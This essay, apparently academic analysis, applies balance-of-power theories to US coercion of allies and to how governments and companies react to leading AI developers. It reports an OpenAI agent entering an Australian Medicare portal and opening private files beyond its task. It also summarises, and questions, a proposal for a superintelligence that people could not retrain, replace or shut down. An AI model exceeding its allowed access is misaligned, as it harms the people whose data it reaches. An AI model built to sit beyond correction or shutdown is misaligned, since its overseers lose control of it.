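The answers from individual countries partly support Walt. The Philippines and Vietnam have had the most serious clashes with China at sea, and respondents in both countries prefer the United States. Malaysia and Brunei also have maritime disputes with China, but respondents there prefer China. Cambodia's government is one of China's closest partners in the region, yet 61 per cent of Cambodian respondents chose the United States, so elite opinion is evidently a poor guide to what some governments do.

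When Lin and colleagues asked how ASEAN should respond to the US-China rivalry, only 6.3 per cent of respondents said it had to pick one of the two powers, while 55.2 per cent wanted it to become more united and resilient. In a later commentary, Lin and Martinus (2026) describe the region as trying to "keep all options open".

### A more coercive United States

Since January 2025 the United States has pressured its allies as well as its rivals. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) describes a strategy of extracting concessions and displays of deference from both. Trump imposed tariffs on allies, raised doubts about whether he would defend them, and threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. If states balance against threats, these actions should have reduced support for the United States.

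American pressure at first mostly produced concessions. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea promised large investments in return for lower tariffs, and Australia, Pakistan and others offered access to critical minerals. Walt says weaker states will put up with such treatment if they rely heavily on the dominant state's market or need its protection against a worse threat. This resembles his older argument that states yield when they are weak and have no other allies.

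Governments that could more easily refuse American demands did so. Brazil would not pardon its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, despite a 40 per cent US tariff, and the United States later lifted part of the tariff because American food prices were rising. India refused to credit Trump with ending its border clashes with Pakistan, and soon faced US tariffs that reached 50 per cent. In August 2025 its prime minister, Narendra Modi, made his first visit to China in seven years.

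Military spending is harder to interpret. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. Trump had demanded this, so it could be a concession. Walt says the increases began well before Trump's re-election and were caused at least as much by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which would make them balancing against Russia. Mearsheimer offered another explanation in 2001, when he wrote that allies were acting more independently because they feared the United States would prove unreliable.

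How governments spend the money can help separate these motives. A government that only feared Russia could keep buying American weapons and relying on American commanders. In 2025 the European Union created a €150 billion loan scheme for arms that limits the share of parts from outside Europe, and Canada agreed to join it. Britain and France announced in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, though each kept control of its own. Waltz wrote in 2000 that if the two countries merged these forces as the core of a European military organisation, the world would begin to treat Europe as a major force. Britain and France remain far from a merger, and European governments have kept buying American weapons, including some for Ukraine.

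Allies have looked for other trading partners too. In January 2026 the European Union concluded a trade agreement with India after nearly two decades of intermittent talks, and Canada and China agreed to lower some tariffs on each other's goods. When Trump threatened Canada with a 100 per cent tariff over its dealings with China, Prime Minister Mark Carney said he had no plans for a full free-trade agreement with China. Allies came closest to military resistance over Greenland, where several European countries sent small groups of soldiers that month. Trump threatened eight countries with tariffs and then dropped the threat.

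Most of this is hedging. Canada and the Europeans are trying to depend less on the United States, but they have not tried to weaken it, and they still want its protection.

Walt predicts that the American strategy will fail in the long run, because countries can turn to other great powers, above all China. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Daniel Drezner similarly argues that using financial and trade networks to coerce allies weakens those networks, while rivals build their own. The political scientist Michael Beckley is more optimistic about American power. He notes that allies still turn to Washington in a crisis, whether to arm Ukraine or protect ships in the Red Sea, and thinks the United States has the means to act alone.

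Beckley may be right about the next few years, since armies and supply chains take a long time to replace. But a country that has no alternative today may be building one, so its continued reliance on the United States does not refute Walt.

### How the forecasts have fared

The period as a whole supports Walt's theory most. The theory explains why America's allies stayed after 1991, why Russia and China drifted away, and why the neighbours that China pressed hardest have resisted it most. It requires an additional explanation for the allies' concessions in 2025, which Walt attributes to dependence.

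Waltz was right that China would rise and that Russia would move towards it, but his theory has needed more exceptions. He allowed that a dominant power may suppress balancing, as he thought the United States had done in Europe, and that governments may ignore the pressures on them and suffer for it later. He also called it a "numerical fallacy" to count how many states bandwagon, since he expected only a strong tendency for major states to balance "when they have to". China arguably did, but if Germany and Japan can rely on the United States for 35 years without counting against the theory, the theory is little help in predicting what a particular great power will do.

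Wohlforth correctly expected a long delay before other states balanced against the United States, and his explanation looks stronger since China's rise, because opposition hardened as the American lead shrank. He and Brooks claimed in 2005 that adapting balance-of-power theory to a unipolar world would bring no analytical benefit, and that claim looks weaker now. Levy and Thompson's account of sea powers fits Europe better than Asia. China faces American ships and aircraft close to its coast, and distance has not made the United States seem harmless to Beijing.

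The allies' response could still change these verdicts. If the United States remains coercive and its allies keep making concessions after they have built up their own forces, Walt will no longer be able to explain those concessions by dependence. NATO's members have given themselves until 2035 to reach their spending target.

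## How governments have reacted to the leading AI powers

In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. On 25 June the European Union, whose citizens the directive had shut out, joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Like the allies that gave way over tariffs in 2025, the EU moved closer to the United States just after the American government had shown it could hurt Europe.

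### How far ahead the leaders are

The American lead over China is very large in private investment, large in computing power and fairly small in notable models. US private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the real ratio is lower. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the performance of groups of chips that train and run AI models) at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists 59 notable models from the United States for 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

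All countries other than these two share the remaining tenth of the computing power, and the gap in spending is growing. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The EU hopes its programme of large AI data centres will attract about a twentieth of that, spread over several years.

The United States' share of computing power is far above the roughly 45 per cent share of military strength at which Fiammenghi expects rivals to give up, but the two kinds of share are not equivalent. China's nuclear weapons and its roughly 2 million industrial robots, some 4.5 times as many as Japan has, don't depend on having the best AI model.

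Countries without a leading developer may care less about the gap between the United States and China than about the gap between closed models and *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. No foreign government can switch off a model that a ministry already has on its own computers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months on standard tests, while estimates from mid-2026 were nearer four months. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and open models may lag further behind those that a developer keeps to itself or offers to a few customers.

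A leader can demand more for access to its models when open models lag further behind. Suppose a country values a year's use of the best American model at 100 and of the best open one at 80. The Americans can ask for up to 20, in money or political concessions, before the country does better with the open model. If the best open model is worth only 50, they can ask for up to 50. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Beijing can also affect how much the Americans can ask for. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models.

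### What makes an AI leader threatening

Investment and computing power are parts of what Walt calls aggregate power, but in the United States they belong mostly to companies. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024. The government does not fully control what those companies do. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A foreign government therefore has to judge the intentions of both the administration and the developers, and guess which would prevail in a dispute.

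Physical distance matters less for software than for armies. An ocean helped to make American armies less alarming to Europe, but a user in Canberra can reach a data centre in Virginia almost as easily as a user in Ottawa can. Countries differ more in how much of their daily business runs on the leader's systems, and Brookings warns that switching will get harder as foreign platforms move from offices into factories and infrastructure. A leader can also seem close when its laws apply beyond its borders. Liu (2026) points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the American Cloud Act can cover data stored abroad on American-owned servers.

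Like the sea powers that Levy and Thompson studied, an AI leader can't use its main strength to occupy a rival, but it can attack computers or refuse service. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Segal thinks companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a quarrel over taxes or online content. A country that uses few American systems depends less on these companies, so it has less to fear from being cut off.

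American intentions are hard to read because the rules keep changing. The Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, and the Trump administration scrapped the tiers. In 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Beijing can reasonably take all this as hostility, while America's allies complain that measures aimed at other countries may cut them off too.

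An *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can break into a foreign government's computers without anyone intending harm. Walt's theory does not obviously account for this, since the break-in reveals no hostile aim. Eyre Crowe's argument that German power was dangerous whatever Germany intended fits this case better.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened private files of general Medicare data, and OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. OpenAI didn't notice the breach until August. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI told the government in September, through a low-level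 public email inbox. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the delay, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that Australian officials were worried and that there were delays on their side too.

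In November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies will have to report breaches and misaligned behaviour, and a new regulator will evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The federal police did not open an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

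Australia did not treat the breach as an act by the United States. On 15 November it signed a further AI agreement with Washington, and Marles said that one of the review's central recommendations was to engage with the leading companies. The government reacted to something an AI system had done rather than to the size of the American lead. That is closer to Walt's theory, in which states respond to threats, than to Waltz's, in which they respond to power, but Australia's response was a proposed law. It can regulate OpenAI because the company wants Australian customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, so the proposal is not yet much of a test of whether a middle power can make a leading developer do something it dislikes.

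### Joining the American side

Pax Silica, the agreement that the EU joined in June, is an American initiative on the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI requires. The United States signed its declaration on 12 December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed. India signed on 20 February 2026, which Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described as another sign that the two countries were mending relations after a turbulent year. France at first opposed the EU joining. By August, the pact had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on AI opportunities, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank.

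The Pax Silica declaration requires little of its members because it is not binding, and they can take part in shared investment projects. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions security of supply and new opportunities for European business, so the EU's stated reasons include both fear and profit.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of these partners went further in the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, in which the ten call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and agree to set up working groups. The text refers to "hostile actors" without naming China. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "exclusive groupings" the next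 day.

Japan and India joined the stronger side in AI, but they also have reason to fear China, so by Walt's definition they may be balancing, as the west Europeans were during the Cold War. That definition fits Qatar and the Emirates much less well, since China has no quarrel with either.

The Emirates are an example of what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit, and they got the best deal of any state that sided with a leading AI power. Chatham House, the London institute, describes how they used their capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and to gain access to advanced models. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, says the Trump administration scrapped the three tiers mainly because they stood in the way of an export deal with the Emirates.

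Washington also promotes its technology to countries with less to offer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export American AI as a package, with a group of companies supplying the chips, data-centre services, models and applications. A buyer gets a working system quickly but will find it harder to replace the supplier of a single part.

Governments most want secure access to the models that American developers restrict. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before their release, but this does not guarantee that British hospitals or banks may use them. The San Francisco Declaration mentions the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not guarantee access to any model. The ten governments have therefore promised to help protect the technology without a written assurance that they can use it.

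### Building at home

China is the clearest case of internal balancing. It is the only country besides the United States with a full range of leading developers, and its current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of industrial policy.

Middle powers have started smaller programmes. Japan's Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and other machines, and South Korea supports competing groups of domestic companies. Liu writes that Britain's Sovereign AI unit invests in start-ups as a venture capital firm would. The EU announced InvestAI in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion, and in July 2026 invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centres.

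Most of this makes a country stronger without making it independent. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the American government could stop Nvidia from selling. A state that bought its weapons from the rival it was arming against would have the same problem. Noetra's sponsors may not be balancing against anyone, since a robotics industry is worth having no matter who leads in AI.

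### Coalitions and countries on both sides

The largest new grouping outside Pax Silica is China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has offered to help developing countries build AI capabilities and has proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. For Beijing, the organization is a form of external balancing, though its poorer members may only want free models.

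Middle powers have not formed a comparable coalition. Europe comes closest, with shared supercomputers and research programmes, but these have not produced a leading model. An earlier attempt, Gaia-X, was meant to link European cloud companies into an alternative to the large American providers. It had a standards association but little capital, and Brookings notes that no single party was responsible for delivering a product.

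Kazakhstan hedges more openly than any other country. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and then became a founding member of the Chinese organisation, making it the only country known to belong to both. In August, a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the opportunities statement leaked to the press. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the draft as saying that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody has established whether Washington sent the letter.

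The letter doesn't name China, and Brookings worries that its wording could also cover an independent project by America's allies. If so, Washington would be trying to prevent both hedging and external balancing. Most hedgers are less exposed than Kazakhstan because they mix suppliers without joining any group. Chatham House cites Japan, which uses American chips and cloud services but funds its own Japanese-language models. A ministry can also run a Chinese open model on its own machines without signing a treaty.

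### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

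The Chinese account was vaguer. As cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent added that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that on the same day Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

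Talks between the two leading AI powers would not surprise Waltz, because the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated over weapons while building more of them. The talks matter more to other governments, because if the two leaders settle the military rules between themselves, a middle power has less to offer as a go-between and less chance of playing one against the other.

### What advisers tell middle powers to do

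Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises the democracies in the AI supply chain to bargain with the United States. It expects American companies to develop *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and thinks the United States could end up producing nearly all of the world's output. But it argues that America needs its allies' chips and support to beat China, so these democracies should demand in return the same access to leading models that American companies have. They can strengthen their position by hosting data centres and buying shares in AI developers. If Washington refuses, Forethought says they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

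The plan combines Schweller's rewards with Waltz's observation that the weaker side appreciates its allies more. China should pay more for Dutch chipmaking machines than the United States does, since it can't get the best ones. But a threat to change sides is hard to believe from Japan or India, given their quarrels with China. Walt would expect both to put up with a good deal from Washington before switching. Switching might not protect their access either, because although the United States might cut it off, China is considering doing the same.

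Forethought proposes a second demand in case the allies lose their economic leverage: the United States should design its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack or subjugate other countries. This would solve the problem that weakened Napoleon's offers, because the leader could not go back on its promise later. Forethought acknowledges that Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, replace it or switch it off, which means permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Allies would find it very hard to verify that Americans had no way left to do any of these things, and a US government confident that it could win without allies would have no reason to agree. Forethought therefore wants allies to press for this early.

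Leicht thinks most governments will not bargain well because they don't know what is at stake. When the Biden administration announced its three tiers, India fell into the second and the EU's members were split between tiers, but he saw no serious reaction from their leaders. This is the simplest form of Schweller's underbalancing, in which states fail to recognise the danger. Leicht doubted that any single event would make them recognise it, and the June cut-off gives his view some support. The EU signed Pax Silica within weeks, although it also opened bidding for gigafactories on 30 July.

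Chatham House describes several ways governments can respond to the leading AI powers, one of which is to specialise in something the leaders can't do without. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Austria-Hungary had similar leverage over Germany in 1914. Britain inadvertently gave up such an asset in 2014 when it let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind for over $500 million, a sale Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

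A chokepoint loses value when its owner uses it. Liu notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so the Dutch government does not have sole control over this equipment, its best asset. Specialising probably helps a country more by giving the leader a reason to treat it well than by giving it a way to coerce the leader.

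Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their resources without trying to match the leaders. They would share large training runs and computing centres, and concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the supplier. Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing programmes could provide tens of billions. Its most practical idea is to use existing government spending. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, and promising to buy some of these from companies in the participating countries would help those companies borrow.

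Liu, writing for the Bennett School at Cambridge, prefers small coalitions whose members supply different parts of one product. Her example is the supply chain for AI chips' optical components, which includes French, Israeli, Swedish and American firms. It illustrates interdependence better than independence, since one of the links is in the United States.

Both proposals are mild forms of external balancing, and both face the free-rider problem, because a country that gets good terms from Washington on its own has less reason to pay into a common fund. Qin broke up its opponents' alliances with separate offers of this kind. The Brookings proposal would give members access to shared computers and models only in proportion to what they contribute, and would let a large majority overrule a member that holds out. Those rules would discourage free riding once the group exists, but they leave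 open who would pay first.

Tran suggests a different role for "technological swing states" such as South Korea, Singapore and India. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its answers, and neither leading power trusts what the other says about its systems. A capable third country could gain influence by testing and certifying models for both. In the meantime, it would delay commitments and side with each power on different issues. None of the three theories predicts this strategy, which is closest to what Schroeder called transcending, in which states try to end a conflict through common rules.

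All three of Tran's countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which makes it harder for Beijing to accept them as neutral inspectors. Because Trump has rejected international regulation, they have little to certify for now.

Some of the strategies also conflict. A country that threatens to sell its chipmaking machines to China can't ask Washington to trust it as a referee. Specialising does help with bargaining, because a government needs something scarce to withhold, and pooling would help both if it stopped the leader from negotiating with each country separately. Most middle powers have no company like ASML, so their realistic choice is to join on the leader's terms or use open models that are some months old. The second option is worse the further those models lag behind the leader's. It is unclear whether anyone could act in time to carry out more drastic ideas, such as a coalition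 to halt superintelligence or threats to sabotage data centres.

### Announcements, money and the three theories

Most of the agreements have no money behind them, and most of the money has yet to buy anything.

| Measure | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration | None in the text | Five working groups proposed |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public; at least €20 billion private hoped for | Bidding opened in July; first sites expected around mid-2028 |
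| Noetra (Japan) | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | First general model planned for around fiscal 2028 |
| Australian AI regulator | No sum announced | Bill planned for 2027 |
| Five largest American spenders | More than $700 billion in 2026 | Construction under way |

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund connected with the declaration and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, but questions how the United States would pay for them. The site is little known, and even if the figures are right, they are tiny compared with what one American company spends on data centres. In Europe, the public commitment has shrunk from the €20 billion the EU spoke of for gigafactories in 2025 to half that in the tender, with private investors expected to provide the rest.

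Waltz's theory explains China's reaction but hardly any other country's. He could fairly reply that the others are not free to choose, or that no coalition of theirs would be strong enough, since the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in 2025. But the theory would then make a prediction about only one country.

Walt's theory better fits Japan, South Korea, Australia and India, which fear China and joined the more distant United States against it. It fits Europe less well, because the EU signed even though the United States had imposed tariffs on it, threatened Denmark over Greenland and cut off access to two AI models. Dependence explains this, as it did in 2025, though Europe's fear of Chinese control over minerals may also have mattered.

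Schweller's account fits the Emirates and Kazakhstan best, and probably Qatar. He would also expect them to leave if the rewards stopped. But all the joiners are weak evidence for any theory, because signing requires little of them. A government that signs a non-binding declaration, buys Nvidia chips and lets its ministries use Chinese open models has not yet had to give anything up.

The choice would have serious consequences if Washington sent the draft letter and intended to act on it. Even governments that wanted to balance would have few results for a while, because they are buying American chips for the effort and their first large projects will not be ready until about 2028.

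## How companies have reacted to the leading AI developers

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX had just bought. SpaceX also owns xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors. Cursor had built part of its business on a leading developer's models, much as a small state might rely on a great power for protection, and the change of owner put its access to them at risk. Knowing how companies differ from states helps when applying theories about states to such disputes.

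### What a company stands to lose

Companies disappear far more often than states. Santa Fe Institute's *Company mortality* (2015) describes research showing that publicly traded firms disappear at the same rate whatever their age or industry. About half are gone within a decade, but that includes firms lost to mergers and buyouts, which can make the owners rich. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a code editor, and to hire its chief executive and some of his staff. A competitor bought the rest of the company a few days later.

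Waltz's condition for joining a likely winner is that losing is safe, and companies meet it because their owners can sell. But companies also fail often, which gives them a stronger reason than states have to copy a leader's innovations, a form of internal balancing.

Mergers can help either the leader or the firms trailing it. Two trailing firms that merge can no longer leave the work of competing with the leader to each other, which solves a problem that allied states rarely solve. But the leader can buy the firms that might have united against it.

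Courts make a leader's promises easier to trust. In the earlier example of a leader and two followers, doubt about the leader's promise made the followers much more willing to resist. A supplier with a five-year contract has less reason for doubt because it can sue if the leader doesn't pay. Courts also help coalitions, since partners in a joint venture can hold each other to their contributions. But a contract protects a company only until it expires, and a court will rarely force a leader to renew it.

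Competition law limits cooperation between rivals, who can usually agree on a technical standard but not on prices or output. It also restrains leaders. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Rivals can also bring cases themselves, which costs far less than building a competitive model. In August 2025, xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT on iPhones.

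On balance, these differences favour joining the leader. That would change if owners came to fear something worse than bankruptcy, such as a developer whose AI could seize political power. Selling their shares would not protect them from that, so they would be in the position of Waltz's threatened states.

A company's reaction also depends on whether it competes with the leader, supplies it or buys from it. A rival loses business as the leader grows, while a supplier gets more orders and a customer gets a better product. Suppliers and customers still want the leader to have competitors, because otherwise it could dictate prices to them. Many AI companies have several of these relationships at once. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI, sells it computing power, uses its models in Office and trains models of its own.

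### One model for countries and computer companies

In 1993 the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett published *landscape theory*, which predicts how a group will split into two camps. They first tested it on how European countries split before the Second World War. In 1995 Axelrod and four colleagues applied it to computer companies.

The model needs two inputs: the size of each country, and a score for how well each pair of countries gets on. For Europe, Axelrod and Bennett measured size by population, industry and military strength. They based the scores on ethnic conflicts, religion, border disputes, recent wars and types of government. The model then calculates each country's *frustration*:

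F = sum of (other country's size × score for the pair × distance)

The distance is 0 for two countries in the same camp and 1 for two in opposite camps. Suppose country C has a score of +1 with A, whose size is 5, and −1 with B, whose size is 4. If C sides with A, only B is in the opposite camp, and C's frustration is −4. If C sides with B, its frustration is +5. Lower is better, so C sides with A. Countries change camps one at a time until none can lower its frustration by moving. The process may end in different arrangements depending on where it starts.

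Given 1936 data on 17 European countries, the model had two stopping points. The better one put every country except Poland and Portugal in its eventual wartime camp. Only 154 of the 65,536 possible ways to divide the countries, about 0.2 per cent, would have done as well. But Axelrod and Bennett already knew how the war had turned out when they chose what to include in the scores, so this was not a forecast.

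The physicist Serge Galam also disputed the model, arguing in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998) that it does not contain most of the results claimed for it, and offered a different one. Hatamian, in *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, kept the basic method but let countries stay neutral or accounted for the distance between them. Either change alone took Portugal out of the Axis camp. The original model had misplaced Portugal partly because it gave countries only two choices, a problem that many studies of balancing share.

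The companies in the 1995 study were choosing between rival versions of Unix, an operating system. AT&T, which owned Unix, had allied with Sun, the leading maker of technical workstations. Other manufacturers feared that the two would control Unix, so in May 1988 several of them set up the Open Software Foundation to develop an alternative. AT&T, Sun and their allies then formed Unix International.

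Axelrod and his colleagues assumed that a company prefers a large alliance but dislikes sharing it with rivals, especially close ones. They estimated the sizes of nine companies and counted two as close rivals if both specialised in workstations or both sold a broad range of computers. The model again had two stopping points. One placed eight of the nine companies correctly and the other only five, the fewest possible when dividing nine companies into two unnamed camps.

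Placing eight of the nine companies correctly is less impressive than it sounds, because about 4 per cent of all possible divisions would do as well and the model had two attempts. Its one error was IBM, which it put with AT&T and Sun although IBM had helped to found the opposing group. The model includes who is in each camp and how closely they compete, but not the fear that one company will control a system everyone needs. Walt's theory would be more likely to explain IBM's choice.

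The two camps made peace in 1993, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows NT, which threatened every company in both. Like Pergamum and Rhodes, they had spent years resisting one leader when another was the greater threat.

### A common standard against Nvidia

Nvidia's chips exchange data through NVLink, a proprietary connection that makes it hard for buyers to mix in other companies' chips. In May 2024 AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced a shared alternative called UALink. Amazon and Apple joined later. The first version of the standard, published in April 2025, can connect up to 1,024 chips.

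This is external balancing, though the members give up little, because they can keep buying Nvidia's chips while they work on it. AMD and Intel are old rivals, but in the landscape model they can still belong to the same camp, because Nvidia is a much larger rival to both.

Nvidia responded in May 2025 by letting some other companies' chips connect through NVLink. In September it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which would design processors to work with NVLink. Amazon said in December that its next AI chip, Trainium4, would also support NVLink. Intel and Amazon didn't have to leave UALink to do this, so both were hedging. UALink may have helped its members before it had many products, if Nvidia opened NVLink because it expected a competing standard. Nvidia may also have opened it just to sell more equipment.

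### Why companies give models away

A trailing company can weaken a leader by giving away something the leader charges for. In July 2023, Meta began letting almost anyone download its Llama models. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business and complained about Apple's restrictions on Meta's apps. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to push down the price of AI models.

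Meta's policy on releasing model weights changed as its models improved. Muse Spark, released in April 2026 without open weights, scored 154.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' abilities. The best OpenAI model then available scored 157.9. This suggests that Meta gave models away while it was behind and stopped once it had one good enough to sell. But it released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, which doesn't fit that pattern.

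Leading developers can give models away too. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores 140.6 in Epoch AI's table, and two days later it began selling GPT-5, which scores 150.0. Companies that wanted a free model could now get one from OpenAI, while OpenAI kept the weights of its best model private.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026. The leaders can therefore still charge more for tasks that only their models can do.

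### Deals with the leading developers

Cloud companies, chipmakers and device makers have mostly joined the leading developers.

| Date | Companies | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AMD and OpenAI | OpenAI to use 6 gigawatts' worth of AMD chips; AMD to give it rights to up to 160 million shares |
| October 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft to hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI, which will buy $250 billion of cloud services |
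| November 2025 | Amazon and OpenAI | OpenAI to buy $38 billion of cloud services over seven years |
| November 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $15 billion invested in Anthropic, which will buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| January 2026 | Apple and Google | Apple to base its own models on Google's Gemini for several years |

The deals involve large sums, but few of the companies have committed to a single developer. Microsoft reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic within three weeks of each other. Amazon was already one of Anthropic's largest investors when it signed with OpenAI.

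AMD allied with OpenAI, a leader in AI models, to compete with Nvidia, the leader in chips. It offered OpenAI about a tenth of the company at a cent a share, provided that OpenAI's chip orders came through and AMD's share price rose far enough. The deal also made OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia. AMD's contract was bandwagoning in the market for models and balancing in the market for chips, so it would be hard to record in a count of alliances.

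Apple's choice fits Waltz's condition well. Google makes Android, the main competitor to the iPhone's operating system. A state would hesitate to rely on such a direct rival, but Apple had a contract, plenty of money and other developers to turn to if Google treated it badly.

### When a leader withdraws access

Contracts protected Cursor less well. OpenAI proposed ending Cursor's access on 12 November, which gave the company about eleven weeks to prepare. Anthropic had done something similar to Windsurf in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice.

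Competing AI developers wanted the users of both editors, which put the editors in a position similar to that of buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states are especially likely to lose their independence because each rival fears that the other will take them first. Unlike the rulers of a buffer state, a software company's owners can profit from that fear by selling to the highest bidder.

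The threat to Cursor was also limited because the company could still offer other developers' models. Its case shows the risk of joining a leader that has, or may acquire, a competing product. It is weaker evidence of the risk to customers such as banks or hospitals, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to cut them off.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, could affect many more companies. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026 and promised to leave the site open. It has a good reason to keep that promise as long as open models increase demand for its chips, but less reason to make those models run equally well on AMD's.

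Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Nvidia all invested in Hugging Face in 2023, when it was valued at $4.5 billion. Any of Nvidia's fellow investors that kept their shares stood to nearly triple their money by letting Nvidia, the leader in chips, take over a site they all used. States threatened by a rising power are seldom offered such a gain. Regulators can also make a promise of openness a legal condition of a purchase, as China did when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020.

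### How long a developer stays in front

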